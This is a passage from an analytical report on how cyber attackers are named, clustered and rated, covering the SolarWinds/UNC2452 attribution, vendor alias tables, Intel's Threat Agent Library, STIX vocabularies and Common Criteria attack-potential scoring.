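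where *N* is the number of clusters and *n* is the number in which *t* appears. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 clusters used a popular remote-control tool and five used a custom backdoor. The logarithms are about 0.69 and 5.3, so the backdoor counts for nearly eight times as much in a cluster that used both equally often.

The model then measures how similar two clusters are by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights. The cosine is 1 if the clusters use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms. Cluster size does not affect the result, so a small new cluster can match a well-documented group.

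To decide how much each topic should count, FireEye randomly split established groups into thousands of fake clusters and fitted a regression to predict which pairs came from the same group. This avoids analysts having to guess the weights, but it depends on the established groups being correct. The fake clusters are probably also easier to match than real ones, because two random samples of a group's past activity will look alike, while a group that has just replaced its tools may look new. The model's matches are only suggestions, and analysts still decide whether to merge the clusters.

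Behaviour alone is weak evidence that two names refer to the same group. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) searched public catalogues for behaviours specific to one group. Even after the researchers added exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques from threat reports, 64% of groups had no behaviour that set them apart.

### UNC2452

FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (December 2020) disclosed that attackers had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to monitor their networks. FireEye called the attackers UNC2452 and considered them highly skilled. Their skill made them harder to identify, because they often used separate infrastructure for each intrusion and one of their programs shared no code with any malware FireEye had seen. Analysts therefore had little to match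 on two corners of the Diamond Model, infrastructure and capability.

Other companies used different names, according to *Attacker List and Name Equivalences* (2021): Dark Halo (Volexity), SolarStorm (Palo Alto Networks), StellarParticle (CrowdStrike) and Nobelium (Microsoft). Recorded Future (2020) compared the attackers' techniques with those of known groups, including APT29 and APT41, but did not try to determine who was responsible.

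In April 2021 the US and UK governments attributed the attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Their statements mentioned APT29 (MITRE ATT&CK, *APT29*), a group that Mandiant had tracked for years. Mandiant did not merge UNC2452 into APT29 at that point, and by the end of the year it had two more clusters to classify. *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe* (Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues, 2021) describes UNC2652, which sent phishing emails to diplomatic organisations, and UNC3004, which reached governments and businesses through their cloud providers. Microsoft had already put both under Nobelium. Mandiant thought it "plausible" that all three clusters were one group but didn't have enough evidence to say so with high confidence. Doug Bienstock, a Mandiant manager, said in an interview that the clusters might be different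 teams or units but that "we don't really know" (Urgent Communications, *Russian actors behind SolarWinds attack hit global businesses, governments*).

Mandiant merged UNC2652 into APT29 in April 2022. By May it had also merged UNC2452 into APT29, about 17 months after the discovery and a year after the governments' announcement. Security Solutions Media's *UNC2452 attacks traced back to Russian espionage group* (2022) reports that Mandiant based the UNC2452 merger on first-hand data and an extensive comparison of the two groups.

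*Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) defends this caution because the provisional name let Mandiant publish technical details quickly without rushing the attribution. It also distinguishes confidence from specificity, since analysts may be very sure that a Russian state sponsor was behind an attack but less sure which Russian group carried it out. The drawback is that the reports from 2020 still use the provisional name, UNC2452, so anyone researching APT29 has to know both names.

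### What the names encode

| Company | Example | What the name encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, before Google's new system | APT29, FIN7, UNC2452 | Prefix for state-backed, financially motivated or uncategorised; the number is only a label |
| CrowdStrike | Cozy Bear | Animal for country or type: Bear for Russia, Panda for China, Kitten for Iran, Spider for criminals, Jackal for hacktivists |
| Microsoft, since April 2023 | Midnight Blizzard | Weather for country or type: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Tempest for financially motivated criminals |
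| Recorded Future | RedDelta | Colour from the country's flag, plus a word from the NATO phonetic alphabet |
| Google, since July 2026 | ICE RELIC | Second word for country or type: RELIC for Russia, CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea, COMET for criminals |

Mandiant's numbers are nominal, like the football shirt numbers in Stevens's example, and don't indicate a group's country. APT41 is Chinese, APT42 is Iranian, APT44 is Russian and APT45 is North Korean.

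Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) gives this as a reason for abandoning them. Google also had to combine two systems, because Mandiant and Google's Threat Analysis Group had been naming the same attackers separately. In the new system, the first word identifies the group. Google takes this word from an earlier name where it can, so TEMP.Hermit became HERMIT NEPTUNE. Otherwise, it generates a random word that analysts check. Google began by renaming several dozen of the most active groups and still uses UNC numbers for clusters in the early stages of investigation.

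The second word stands for motivation, attribution or type of activity, whichever Google considers most important for defence. This mixes criteria, as the government lists of actor types do. A North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency would presumably be a NEPTUNE, the word for its country, because CyberScoop's *Google’s solution to hacker name confusion?* describes COMET as the word for financially motivated groups with no ties to a state. The name would then not show the group's motive. Microsoft states explicitly that anyone acting for a government counts as a nation-state actor, whether the purpose is espionage, financial gain or retribution.

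A name that indicates the group's country is easier to remember but makes mistakes more awkward to correct. If analysts discover that a group they thought was Russian is Iranian, Google will have to replace RELIC with ION in its name, whereas a number could have stayed the same.

### Twelve names for Sandworm

Sandworm is Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Bug's *Google ima vlastiti sustav naziva za hakerske skupine* lists nine other names for it: Seashell Blizzard, IRIDIUM, VOODOO BEAR, BE2, UAC-0113, Blue Echidna, PHANTOM, BlackEnergy Lite and APT44.

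Some of these names exist because a single company renamed the group. Microsoft called it IRIDIUM when it named groups after chemical elements, and later replaced that name with Seashell Blizzard. *Unearthing APT44* (Roncone, Black and colleagues, 2024) uses Mandiant's name, APT44, and also gives FROZENBARENTS, the name that Google's Threat Analysis Group used. In July 2026 Google replaced both with SANDWORM RELIC, bringing the total to twelve names. BE2 and BlackEnergy Lite refer to BlackEnergy, a family of malware that the group used, so using them as names for the group confuses the attackers with their tools.

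Security companies' names for Sandworm have not always covered the same people, even though investigators have identified it as a specific military unit, the GRU's Unit 74455. *Attacker List and Name Equivalences* noted in 2021 that FireEye appeared to group Unit 74455 with Unit 26165, the GRU unit behind APT28. CrowdStrike had separate names for them, Voodoo Bear and Fancy Bear. If the list was right, one of FireEye's groups corresponded to two of CrowdStrike's.

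### Why a one-to-one table cannot be right

Suppose company A investigates the break-ins at the hearing-aid company and the two other manufacturers, a pump maker and a lens maker. It links all three break-ins by their malware and calls the intruders Teapot. Company B, whose customers include the lens maker and a government ministry, finds that the intruders used the same server against both and calls them Lantern.

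A table that lists Teapot and Lantern as the same group implies that whoever stole the hearing-aid designs also broke into the ministry, but neither company has observed one group doing both. Listing them as different groups leaves out the fact that the lens maker appears in both clusters. The lens maker may have had two intruders at once, as some of Mandiant's clients did.

The problem gets worse with a third company. If company C's cluster, Anchor, covers the ministry and an embassy, it overlaps with Lantern but shares no victims with Teapot. A table that lists Teapot and Lantern as aliases, and Lantern and Anchor as aliases, implies that Teapot and Anchor are the same group. That inference is wrong because the table is based on overlap, which, unlike identity, is not transitive.

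Google's caveat about its own new system is that "direct, apples-to-apples comparisons between threat actors are rarely possible", because no two organisations see exactly the same activity. An equals sign between two group names also leaves out how confident analysts are in the match. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* has three labels for the link between a cluster and a named group within Google's own catalogue: "Mandiant Confirmed" for full confidence, "Mandiant Suspected" for high or moderate confidence, and "Possible Association" for low confidence.

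Even a good match can go out of date. According to Infobae, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said that government groups tend to keep consistent objectives, while criminal groups split up and their members come and go. Hackers for hire are also hard to track because they work for clients in many parts of the world.

### Counting 3,287 names

In *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025) combined the published alias lists to see what would follow from accepting all of them. The title refers to the Greek names for the evening star and the morning star, which both turned out to be Venus.

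The researchers took 3,287 names from 15 sources, which covered 13,371 reports. They first removed differences in spelling and style, such as "apt32" and "APT-32" or "Callisto" and "Callisto Group". They then built a graph in which each name is a point and a line joins two names if any of eight alias lists treats them as the same group. They counted every connected set of points as one supposed actor.

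This produced 977 sets of names. About 62% contained a single name, 90% contained four or fewer, and 2% contained 15 or more. The researchers concluded that the confusion is concentrated on a small number of actors. That is true of the sets, but it understates how often a reader will meet a name with aliases. Only about 600 names, roughly 18% of the total, stand alone, and the largest set contains more than 500.

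That largest set cannot be a single group, because it includes both many names associated with the Chinese military and the North Korean groups Lazarus and Andariel. The only link between the two parts is a profile in which the security company Secureworks gave Dark Seoul as another name for its group Bronze Edison. Roa and colleagues do not claim to know whether Secureworks was wrong, but they calculated the link's effect. A set of *n* names implies *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of aliases, so 514 names imply 131,841 pairs. Removing the link leaves sets of 114 and 400 names, which imply 86,241 pairs in total, almost 35% fewer.

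Other mergers were clearly mistakes. The US government used the name Grizzly Steppe for Russian activity in which APT29 and APT28 separately broke into the same political party. Alias lists treated the name as an alias for each group, which turned an SVR group and a GRU group into one actor. Two unrelated campaigns, by DarkHotel and APT37, were both called Operation Daybreak. The encyclopedia that recorded them included a warning not to confuse them, but a list derived from it still did.

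Companies at first attributed intrusions that used the Winnti malware to a "Winnti Group", but researchers later found that several groups were using it. Collier and Ronis say that inconsistent methods and "dubious clustering" made the name increasingly meaningless. Splitting such a group is difficult because many old reports use the broad name without enough detail to show which of the smaller groups was responsible.

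Sets with more names tend to have more reports about them (a correlation of 0.92) and more companies reporting on them (0.88). This is probably because companies give a group more names as more of them study it. Part of the correlation also comes from the method, since wrongly merging two groups adds together their names and their reports.

Merging names may also be less useful than it looks. Roa and colleagues found four names that a malware catalogue associated with six malware families. The full merged set containing those names had 81 names and 321 families, 53.5 times as many families. If all 81 names refer to one group, an analyst who knew only the four was missing most of its malware. If some of the matches are false, an analyst using the larger list will look for malware that the group never used.

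### Repairs and their limits

The best-known public reference is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques with a page for each group. Its editors use public reports to list the other names companies give a group as "associated groups", and warn that the companies' definitions may overlap only partly. The MISP galaxy, a set of public lists attached to an open-source platform for sharing threat information, also records groups' alternative names, with contributions from volunteers.

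References sometimes disagree about whether two names belong to the same group, and a reader who checks only one won't see the disagreement. By September 2024, MITRE's page listed UNC3524 as another name for APT29, according to a copy at SECURITM. Malpedia's *UNC3524*, an entry credited to MISP, treats it as a separate actor whose techniques partly overlap with those of APT28 and APT29.

In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced that they would map their names for hacking groups onto each other's. Google and Unit 42 agreed to contribute. CyberScoop notes that Microsoft and CrowdStrike stressed that they did not want to impose a single naming system. The mapping should be more reliable than a list compiled by outsiders, because analysts at each company can check what the other's name covers.

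Thirteen months later, Google introduced its own naming system. The joint project's mapping between systems can accommodate another one, and Google has promised to preserve other companies' aliases on its platform. SC Media's *Google introduces new cybercrime naming taxonomy, diverging from Microsoft's initiative* therefore goes too far in saying that Google's move appears to sideline the project, which it describes as an attempt at a unified naming convention. But Google's announcement does not mention the project, and every table that used Mandiant's numbers now needs new entries.

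MISP has proposed rules for naming groups that could at least prevent some collisions and misspellings. Roa and colleagues doubt that the industry will adopt a common standard. Astronomers can agree on which star a name refers to because any of them can find the star again by its position. An intrusion, by contrast, ends when the attackers leave, so a company that had no sensors in the victim's network at the time cannot check another company's account. Companies also have commercial reasons not to share their data, and national security laws in many countries forbid it.

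### The politics of names

In 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center complained that Western companies gave Chinese groups names such as "Typhoon", "Panda" and "Dragon". It suggested "Hurricane" or "Koala" instead, according to Bug. The center is a Chinese government body with an obvious interest in discrediting reports of Chinese hacking, but its complaint has some merit. The panda is a symbol of China as a whole, so naming a team of spies after it links them to the country more closely than a number would.

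The categories also show whom a company expects to write about. *Threat actor naming conventions a big mess* (2023) lists CrowdStrike's animals, including a Tiger for India, a Wolf for Turkey and a Crane for South Korea, but none for the United States. The lack of an American animal isn't evidence that American agencies don't hack. Chinese companies such as 360 and Tencent keep their own catalogues, based on what they see in their customers' networks.

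SC Media says Google cited concerns about bias and referred to China's complaints. In its announcement, Google says that random first words remove bias, but it does not mention China's complaints. The second words still divide groups by country, but Google chose words with no obvious connection to those countries, so CASTLE is probably less offensive than Panda.

Memorable names can also glamorise criminals. Jamie Collier of Mandiant defended duller names for this reason, according to Infosecurity Europe, but Google has now decided such names are too hard to remember. In 2023, by contrast, critics compared Microsoft names like Strawberry Tempest and Pistachio Tempest to ice cream flavours.

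### No tier in the name

None of these naming systems records how capable a group is. Google uses RELIC for groups it links to Russia, and Mandiant used FIN for groups it thought were motivated by money. Even the APT prefix marked only state backing.

The UNC prefix is especially easy to misread. A cluster may be uncategorised because it is small and new, or because its members are very good at hiding, and the prefix doesn't show which. FireEye, for example, thought UNC2452 had some of the best operational security it had ever observed.

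Bad matching can also make a group look stronger than it is. If an alias list wrongly combines a group that writes its own exploits with one that steals passwords by phishing, the profile will include both groups' methods and probably more victims than either could have managed alone. To place SANDWORM RELIC on the Defense Science Board's scale, a planner therefore has to check that the same people carried out each intrusion and judge the tier from what they did.

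## Threat agent libraries and the STIX vocabulary

A catalogue of named groups is useful after a break-in, but a company planning its defences also has to consider attackers no analyst has named yet. In 2005 the chipmaker Intel looked for standard descriptions of such attackers and found none with enough detail. It wrote its own, and parts of them later went into STIX, the format security teams use to exchange threat information.

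### Intel's Threat Agent Library

*Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) describes how unclear definitions slowed risk assessments at Intel. Risk managers understood "spy" in very different ways, and "hacker" covered almost anyone who got into a computer for any reason. People renegotiated the definitions as they went along, which Casey calls "threat creep". He also describes a "TV news effect", where too much of the budget goes to defending against the most publicized attackers.

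Nearly two dozen senior specialists spent hundreds of hours on a library of archetypes, or standard profiles of kinds of attacker. They deliberately kept it short because people assessing the risk from internal spies had been considering dozens of combinations of money and skill one at a time, which could add days or weeks to the work. Casey counts 22 archetypes, although his tables list only 21. Eighteen of those are hostile. The other three are the Reckless Employee, the Untrained Employee and the Information Partner, someone with whom the company has chosen to share sensitive data.

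Each archetype is a combination of values for eight attributes. The last column gives the profile of the Mobster, who manages an organised crime group:

| Attribute | Allowed values | Mobster |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Hostile; non-hostile | Hostile |
| Access | Internal; external | External |
| Outcome | Acquisition or theft; business advantage; damage; embarrassment; technical advantage | Acquisition or theft |
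| Limits | Code of conduct; legal; extra-legal, minor; extra-legal, major | Extra-legal, major |
| Resources | Individual; club; contest; team; organisation; government | Organisation |
| Skill | None; minimal; operational; adept | Adept |
| Objective | Copy; deny; destroy; damage; take; don't care | Take |
| Visibility | Overt; covert; clandestine; don't care | Covert |

"Intent" here records only whether the agent means harm, and "limits" records how far the agent will go in breaking the law. A covert attacker hides who is responsible, while a clandestine one also hides the attack. A "contest" is a short-lived gathering, such as a race to see who can break into a target first.

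Intel worried about the Mobster because processors are easy to steal and resell, and it expected methods ranging from manipulating insiders to armed robbery. The Untrained Employee is a non-hostile insider with minimal skill who unknowingly misuses a system. Casey's example is somebody pushing the wrong button. The Legal Adversary, who is suing the company, has as much skill as the Mobster but stays within the law.

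Casey strongly recommended that risk managers choose attributes first and look at the agents' names afterwards, because people have preconceptions about the names. For example, if only someone with internal access could have caused recent damage, the risk manager starts with all the insiders. A high accident rate among untrained staff then points to the Untrained Employee.

This makes the library easier to criticise than the government lists of actor types, because a reader can dispute a single value. The skill value for governments, for example, is worth disputing. Intel linked skill to resources, so a club must have at least minimal skill, a team at least operational skill, and an organisation or government must be adept. The rule permits only 13 of the 24 possible pairs of resources and skill, and it excludes a government that has money but has only just started hiring hackers.

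### From archetypes to a short list of exposures

Intel's method for using the library, Threat Agent Risk Assessment (TARA), dates from December 2009. (MITRE's Threat Assessment & Remediation Analysis is a different method with the same acronym.) According to the abstract of Intel's *Prioritizing Information Security Risks with Threat Agent Risk Assessment* (2010), TARA narrows an immense number of possible attacks to the exposures most likely to occur. It identifies agents whose objectives are reasonably attainable and would cause losses that Intel could not accept.

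*TARA (the Threat Agent Risk Assessment)* (2011) describes the method's three reference libraries. One lists the threat agents, another lists known vulnerabilities and exposures at Intel, and the third lists the agents' objectives and most likely methods. Analysts decide which agents matter, look up their objectives, and work out the methods those agents would probably use. They then compare those methods with the existing routes of attack. CIO Wiki's *Threat Agent Risk Assessment (TARA)* explains that the overlap between the two gives the likely exposures, which analysts rank by the severity of their consequences. Managers spend their security budget on the highest-ranked exposures.

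Suppose the hearing-aid company had tried this a year before its break-in and kept four of the archetypes. It would have dropped the Cyber Vandal, for instance, because a defaced website would have cost it very little.

| Agent | Objective | Likely method | Is the route open? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Miner | Copy the designs | Phish an employee, then exploit a known flaw | Yes, the file server is unpatched | Severe |
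| Disgruntled Employee | Destroy the designs | Delete them using a valid password | Yes, there is no backup | Severe |
| Untrained Employee | None | Email customer records to the wrong person | Yes, nothing checks outgoing email | Moderate |
| Thief | Take laptops | Carry them out of the building | No, guards check bags at the exit | – |

Three exposures remain. The company patches the server, buys a backup, and puts off securing outgoing email until next year. The backup would also help if the ageing disk failed, but Intel's library doesn't cover that risk because it includes only people. Some Intel departments added fires, floods and pandemics themselves.

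The example involves no arithmetic on ranks, but the result depends heavily on which agents the company keeps. If the managers decide that nobody would spy on a maker of hearing aids, they drop the Data Miner, and the unpatched server disappears from the list, even though an ordinary vulnerability scan would have found it. TARA is meant to ignore weaknesses that no likely attacker would use, so a wrong guess about the attackers can hide a weakness the company already knows about.

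The actual intruder was a foreign intelligence service, and the library has no archetype for a state that steals designs over the internet. The Government Spy is a trusted insider, and the Government Cyberwarrior wants to cause disruption on a national scale. The nearest archetype is the Data Miner, an external professional who gathers data. The library has this gap even though Intel published it in 2007, around the time Air Force officers started talking about advanced persistent threats.

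### Motivation

The original library did not record why an agent attacks, because Intel's analysts thought their defences would be the same whether the attacker wanted fame or money. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) explains that using TARA changed their minds. Mobsters generally take only what they can easily turn into cash, whereas someone seeking notoriety ignores assets that wouldn't attract attention. Knowing the motive can also suggest a remedy that isn't technical, such as counselling a disgruntled employee before the grievance leads to sabotage.

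The analysts started with four motivations and hoped that each agent would fit one of them. They ended up with ten: accidental, coercion, disgruntlement, dominance, ideology, notoriety, organisational gain, personal financial gain, personal satisfaction and unpredictable. "Unpredictable" is a motivation in its own right, not a catch-all. Casey's example is a small anarchist group that began shooting at scientists from nanotechnology companies in 2012 because it believed the scientists were making implants that would let governments monitor people's thoughts.

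Intel also added modifiers, the most useful of which separates an organisation's motivation from that of the individual who carries out the attack. A crime group may want an advantage over its rivals, while the individual attacker wants a share of the money or is acting under threat. Casey thinks this difference may explain why earlier attempts to predict organisations' attacks from their motives failed. In the Yahoo case, analysts can use this modifier to record the Russian officers' alleged motive separately from Alexsey Belan's.

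Some of the assignments are debatable. Casey gives hacktivists as an example of cybervandals, whose main motivation is dominance, although the library has two other archetypes for activists, both driven by ideology. The library also has no archetype for a government that steals to raise money, as North Korea does.

### How well archetypes work

Intel's evidence is mostly about time saved. In one manufacturing project, the library cut the time needed for a risk assessment by an estimated 30%, because the experts no longer had to agree on definitions first. By 2015 Intel was claiming a 60% decrease in "risk management time", but it didn't explain how it had measured this.

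The time savings are plausible, but they do not show that the assessments were accurate. Casey expected the library to make assessments more consistent and accurate, but reports no measurement of either. Consistent assessments could still be wrong, because every team that uses the library will overlook any attacker it omits. A better test would be to have several teams assess one system separately, compare the agents they chose, and check those choices against later incidents.

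Other organisations also used the library. In 2007 a working group of government and industry representatives was using it to improve risk management for the US information technology sector. In an email archived as OASIS's *Threat actor classification info for today's meeting* (2016), Casey said its users included the Department of Homeland Security. *Understanding information security threats*, a blog post from the telecommunications company Global Crossing, recommended the library. Bodeau and colleagues included both the library and TARA in their survey of frameworks. This uptake is good evidence that people found the archetypes convenient, but it isn't good evidence that the archetypes predict attacks.

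The library also goes out of date, and more quickly outside Intel. Casey thought an agent's attributes were generally stable, but every six months Intel reviewed how strong a threat each agent posed. Intel kept those ratings secret, so other organisations got only the attributes, which have also aged. For example, the Mobster's objective is to "take", meaning that the victim no longer has the asset. A modern gang that copies a hospital's files and threatens to publish them has a different objective.

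### Intel's categories in STIX

In the same email, Casey offered the library free of charge to the group that was developing STIX. A draft of version 2.0 from that month, July 2016, acknowledges in five of its vocabularies that they contain text copied from Intel (OASIS later dropped one of them, on objectives). In version 2.1, the edition by OASIS (2025) describes a threat actor with five separate vocabularies:

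| Vocabulary | Values |
|---|---|
| Actor type | Activist, competitor, crime syndicate, criminal, hacker, accidental insider, disgruntled insider, nation-state, private sector, sensationalist, spy, terrorist, unknown |
| Role | Agent, director, independent, infrastructure architect, infrastructure operator, malware author, sponsor |
| Sophistication | None, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator, strategic |
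| Resource level | Individual, club, contest, team, organisation, government |
| Motivation | Accidental, coercion, dominance, ideology, notoriety, organisational gain, personal gain, personal satisfaction, revenge, unpredictable |

Analysts can add their own values to the STIX vocabulary, and one actor can have several types and roles. "Private sector" means people who sell attack tools and services, including hackers for hire. NIST's list has no obvious place for them.

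Intel's influence is clearest in the resource levels, which are the same six in the same order, with nearly the same definitions. But STIX no longer requires a minimum skill for each level. The 2016 draft kept that requirement but contradicted itself, because it required a crime syndicate to have at least "expert" skill and also said that a "practitioner", one skill level lower, might have the resources of an organised crime ring.

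An analyst could record the hearing-aid company's intruder as a "spy" from the start, because in STIX the word covers both governments and companies. After investigators identify the intelligence service in June, the analyst adds "nation-state" and sets the resource level to "government". The phishing email and the known flaw suggest only "intermediate" sophistication. Intel's library did not allow this combination of government resources and intermediate sophistication.

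The intelligence service may be far more skilled than this operation showed. STIX offers "unknown" as an actor type but not as a sophistication level, and none of its seven levels means "at least intermediate". Another team that receives the record could easily read "intermediate" as a full assessment rather than a minimum.

### The Defense Science Board's wording in STIX

An earlier vocabulary, STIX's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, had five levels of sophistication, from "aspirant" to "innovator". The 2016 draft also had five and renamed the bottom one "none". Version 2.1 has seven, and five of them closely follow the Defense Science Board's tiers:

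| STIX level | Closest tier | What they share | What differs in STIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Resembles Intel's lowest skill level |
| Minimal | I | Relies on others for tools, delivery and the plan of attack | Adds that these attackers often don't understand their tools |
| Intermediate | Between I and II | Relies on others for tools and delivery | Can plan its own attacks |
| Advanced | II | Develops its own tools from publicly known vulnerabilities | Adds a background in software development |
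| Expert | III | Discovers and uses "unknown malicious code", installs rootkits, targets executives and key users to steal data | Leaves out selling the data to other criminals |
| Innovator | IV | Well-funded professionals who work in teams to discover vulnerabilities and develop exploits | Does not say that they are criminals or states; adds text from the older STIX vocabulary |
| Strategic | V | States that create vulnerabilities by influencing products or the supply chain | Adds responsibility for "APT-level attacks" |
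| – | VI | – | No equivalent |

The match is clearest for "expert", whose definition lists the same unusual combination of features as Tier III, in the same order. The definition also contains the slip "are is adept", as though someone had adapted a sentence about several people and missed a word. None of this wording was in the 2016 draft, so it entered STIX more than three years after the Defense Science Board published its tiers. The vocabulary doesn't credit the board, and the wording may have come directly from the board or through another document.

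OASIS separates skill from resources because a highly skilled attacker may have very few resources, but the borrowed wording weakens that separation. An "innovator" is typically well funded and part of a team, and the definition of "strategic" covers only states, so there is still no suitable level for a gang that bribes a worker at the card reader factory. The definition of "expert" also still includes motive, although STIX has a separate vocabulary for motivation.

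STIX did fix one problem with Tier III by stating that experts attack unknown vulnerabilities, which Tier III only implied with the phrase "unknown malicious code." Leaving out Tier VI also makes some sense, because combining hacking with military force is not a technical skill. But the resource levels don't capture the capacity to run many operations at once either, because "government" is a single level.

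The phrase "APT-level attacks" is harder to defend because it covers only attacks by states that can tamper with products or supply chains, whereas APT1 usually got in with a phishing email.

An analyst who selects "expert" in a STIX tool is applying most of the Defense Science Board's definition of Tier III, probably without knowing it. Tier III is the third of six levels and "expert" is the fifth of seven, so the scales have to be compared by definition rather than by rank. If one analyst places a group in Tier III and another rates it "expert", they agree about the group, but their agreement is not support from two independently designed scales. A framework that cites STIX, as RAND's does for AI model weights, may likewise be relying indirectly on the Defense Science Board. The STIX specification does not record how often analysts use these levels.

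## Standards that rate the attack on a product

A chip maker may sell the same smart card to a bank, a phone network and a passport office, and it cannot know who will attack the card in each place. The Defense Science Board's tiers and the STIX vocabulary don't help much, because they describe the attackers. But a laboratory can try to break the card and record how much effort that takes. The Common Criteria scores that effort regardless of who the attacker is, though one of the main industrial standards still defines its levels by the attacker.

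### IBM's three classes of attacker

Early designers of secure hardware did start from the attacker. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, quote the three classes in a 1991 article about IBM's security products:

| Class | Name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| I | Clever outsiders | Often very intelligent, but may not know the system well and may have only moderately sophisticated equipment; tend to exploit an existing weakness rather than create one |
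| II | Knowledgeable insiders | Have specialised education and experience, potential access to most of the system, and often highly sophisticated tools |
| III | Funded organisations | Can assemble teams of specialists with the most advanced tools, and may recruit Class II attackers |

The classes mix knowledge with affiliation, so a retired chip designer who works alone has the education for Class II but not the access. More seriously, attackers in one class can use another's equipment. Anderson and Kuhn report that students and amateur pay-TV hackers had broken smart cards, and that the tools for exposing a card's working chip cost $30 at a pharmacy. Some pay-TV pirates used a focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and redraw the wiring on a chip. The machine cost several million dollars, but attackers with small budgets could rent time on one.

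A designer who knows only that a card will face Class I attackers therefore can't tell whether it has to withstand an ion beam. The cost of the attack is a better guide, and that cost is low if anyone can rent the machine for an afternoon.

Anderson and Kuhn thought the critical question was whether the attacker could be alone with the device. A service engineer could disable the tamper protection on a common bank device during one visit and extract its keys on the next. Banks were not worried, because they kept the device under observation and controlled service visits closely. Pay-TV companies cannot supervise their cards this way, because subscribers keep them at home.

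### The Common Criteria calculation

Evaluators who apply the Common Criteria follow the method in Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). The international standard ISO/IEC 18045:2022 has the same content, according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024). For each attack that works, the evaluator scores the attack on five factors and adds up the points. The total is the attack potential needed to carry out the attack.

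| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a fortnight 2; a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for each further month up to six; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none, which rules the attack out |
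| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the flaw, developing the method and carrying out the attack. Expertise is general knowledge of the technology, while knowledge of the product covers its particular design. Design information is "restricted" if the developer shares it with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, and "critical" if only a few individuals know it. Access is "easy" if the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire, whereas bespoke equipment is custom-made, tightly controlled or very expensive.

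The factors can substitute for each other. A better tool may save weeks, for example, so the evaluator looks for the least demanding version of each attack. One cheap attack is enough to sink a product, however expensive the others are. If *S* is the set of successful attacks that the evaluator knows of, the score that matters is

min over *a* in *S* of (time + expertise + knowledge + opportunity + equipment).

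The table has no points for motivation, although the method's general definition of attack potential includes it. According to Common Criteria, motivation can indicate how likely an attack is, how valuable the asset is, and how much skill and money the attacker will commit. But nobody can derive a probability from motivation except in extreme cases, the value of an asset is subjective, and the table already has rows for the attacker's skill and tools.

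Who is likely to attack still matters earlier, when the developer uses a risk assessment outside the standard to decide how much resistance to claim. The developer can choose from levels AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, which are named after the standard's abbreviation for vulnerability analysis.

### An attack worth 18 points

Suppose an expert takes three weeks to defeat an electronic lock for hospital medicine cabinets. She needs the lock itself for only a few hours, and spends the rest of the time analysing recordings of its power consumption.

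| Factor | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks, so up to one month | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | A restricted technical manual | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | A specialised power analysis tool | 4 |
| **Total** | | **18** |

The evaluator then looks up the total:

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product meets | Levels it fails |
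|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | None |

The attack scores 18 points, which puts it in the Moderate band. "Moderate" describes the attack potential needed to defeat the lock, so the lock resists only attackers with potential up to Enhanced-Basic. It therefore meets AVA_VAN.1 to 3 and fails AVA_VAN.4 and 5.

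If the expert had needed five weeks instead of three, the time would have scored 7 and the total would have been 21, enough for the lock to meet AVA_VAN.4. The table also scores time and expertise on the same scale, so needing two months instead of one adds three points, as does needing an expert rather than a proficient person. Common Criteria states that the values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. It adds that several flaws with high individual scores may be easier to exploit in combination.

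The top rating, Beyond High, takes less to reach than its name suggests. An expert who works alone for seven months, with standard equipment, public information and unlimited access, scores 19 points for time and 6 for expertise. That total of 25, out of a possible 57, is already Beyond High. A product can therefore pass AVA_VAN.5 even though a patient expert working alone can break it, and the certificate is weak evidence that the product would withstand a state in the Defense Science Board's Tier V.

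### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method gives one score to the whole attack. Smart card makers and their customers wanted to separate the effort of discovering an attack from the effort of repeating it, because one person may publish a method that thousands of others then use. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) calls these two phases identification and exploitation. Evaluators score each phase separately and add the results.

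In the exploitation phase, evaluators assume that a different attacker has a script with step-by-step instructions from the first. This is deliberately pessimistic, since rival criminal gangs may not share their methods. If the expert had attacked a bank card instead of a lock, the scores might be:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 3 | Several hours | 3 |
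| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 2 | Nothing beyond the script | 0 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
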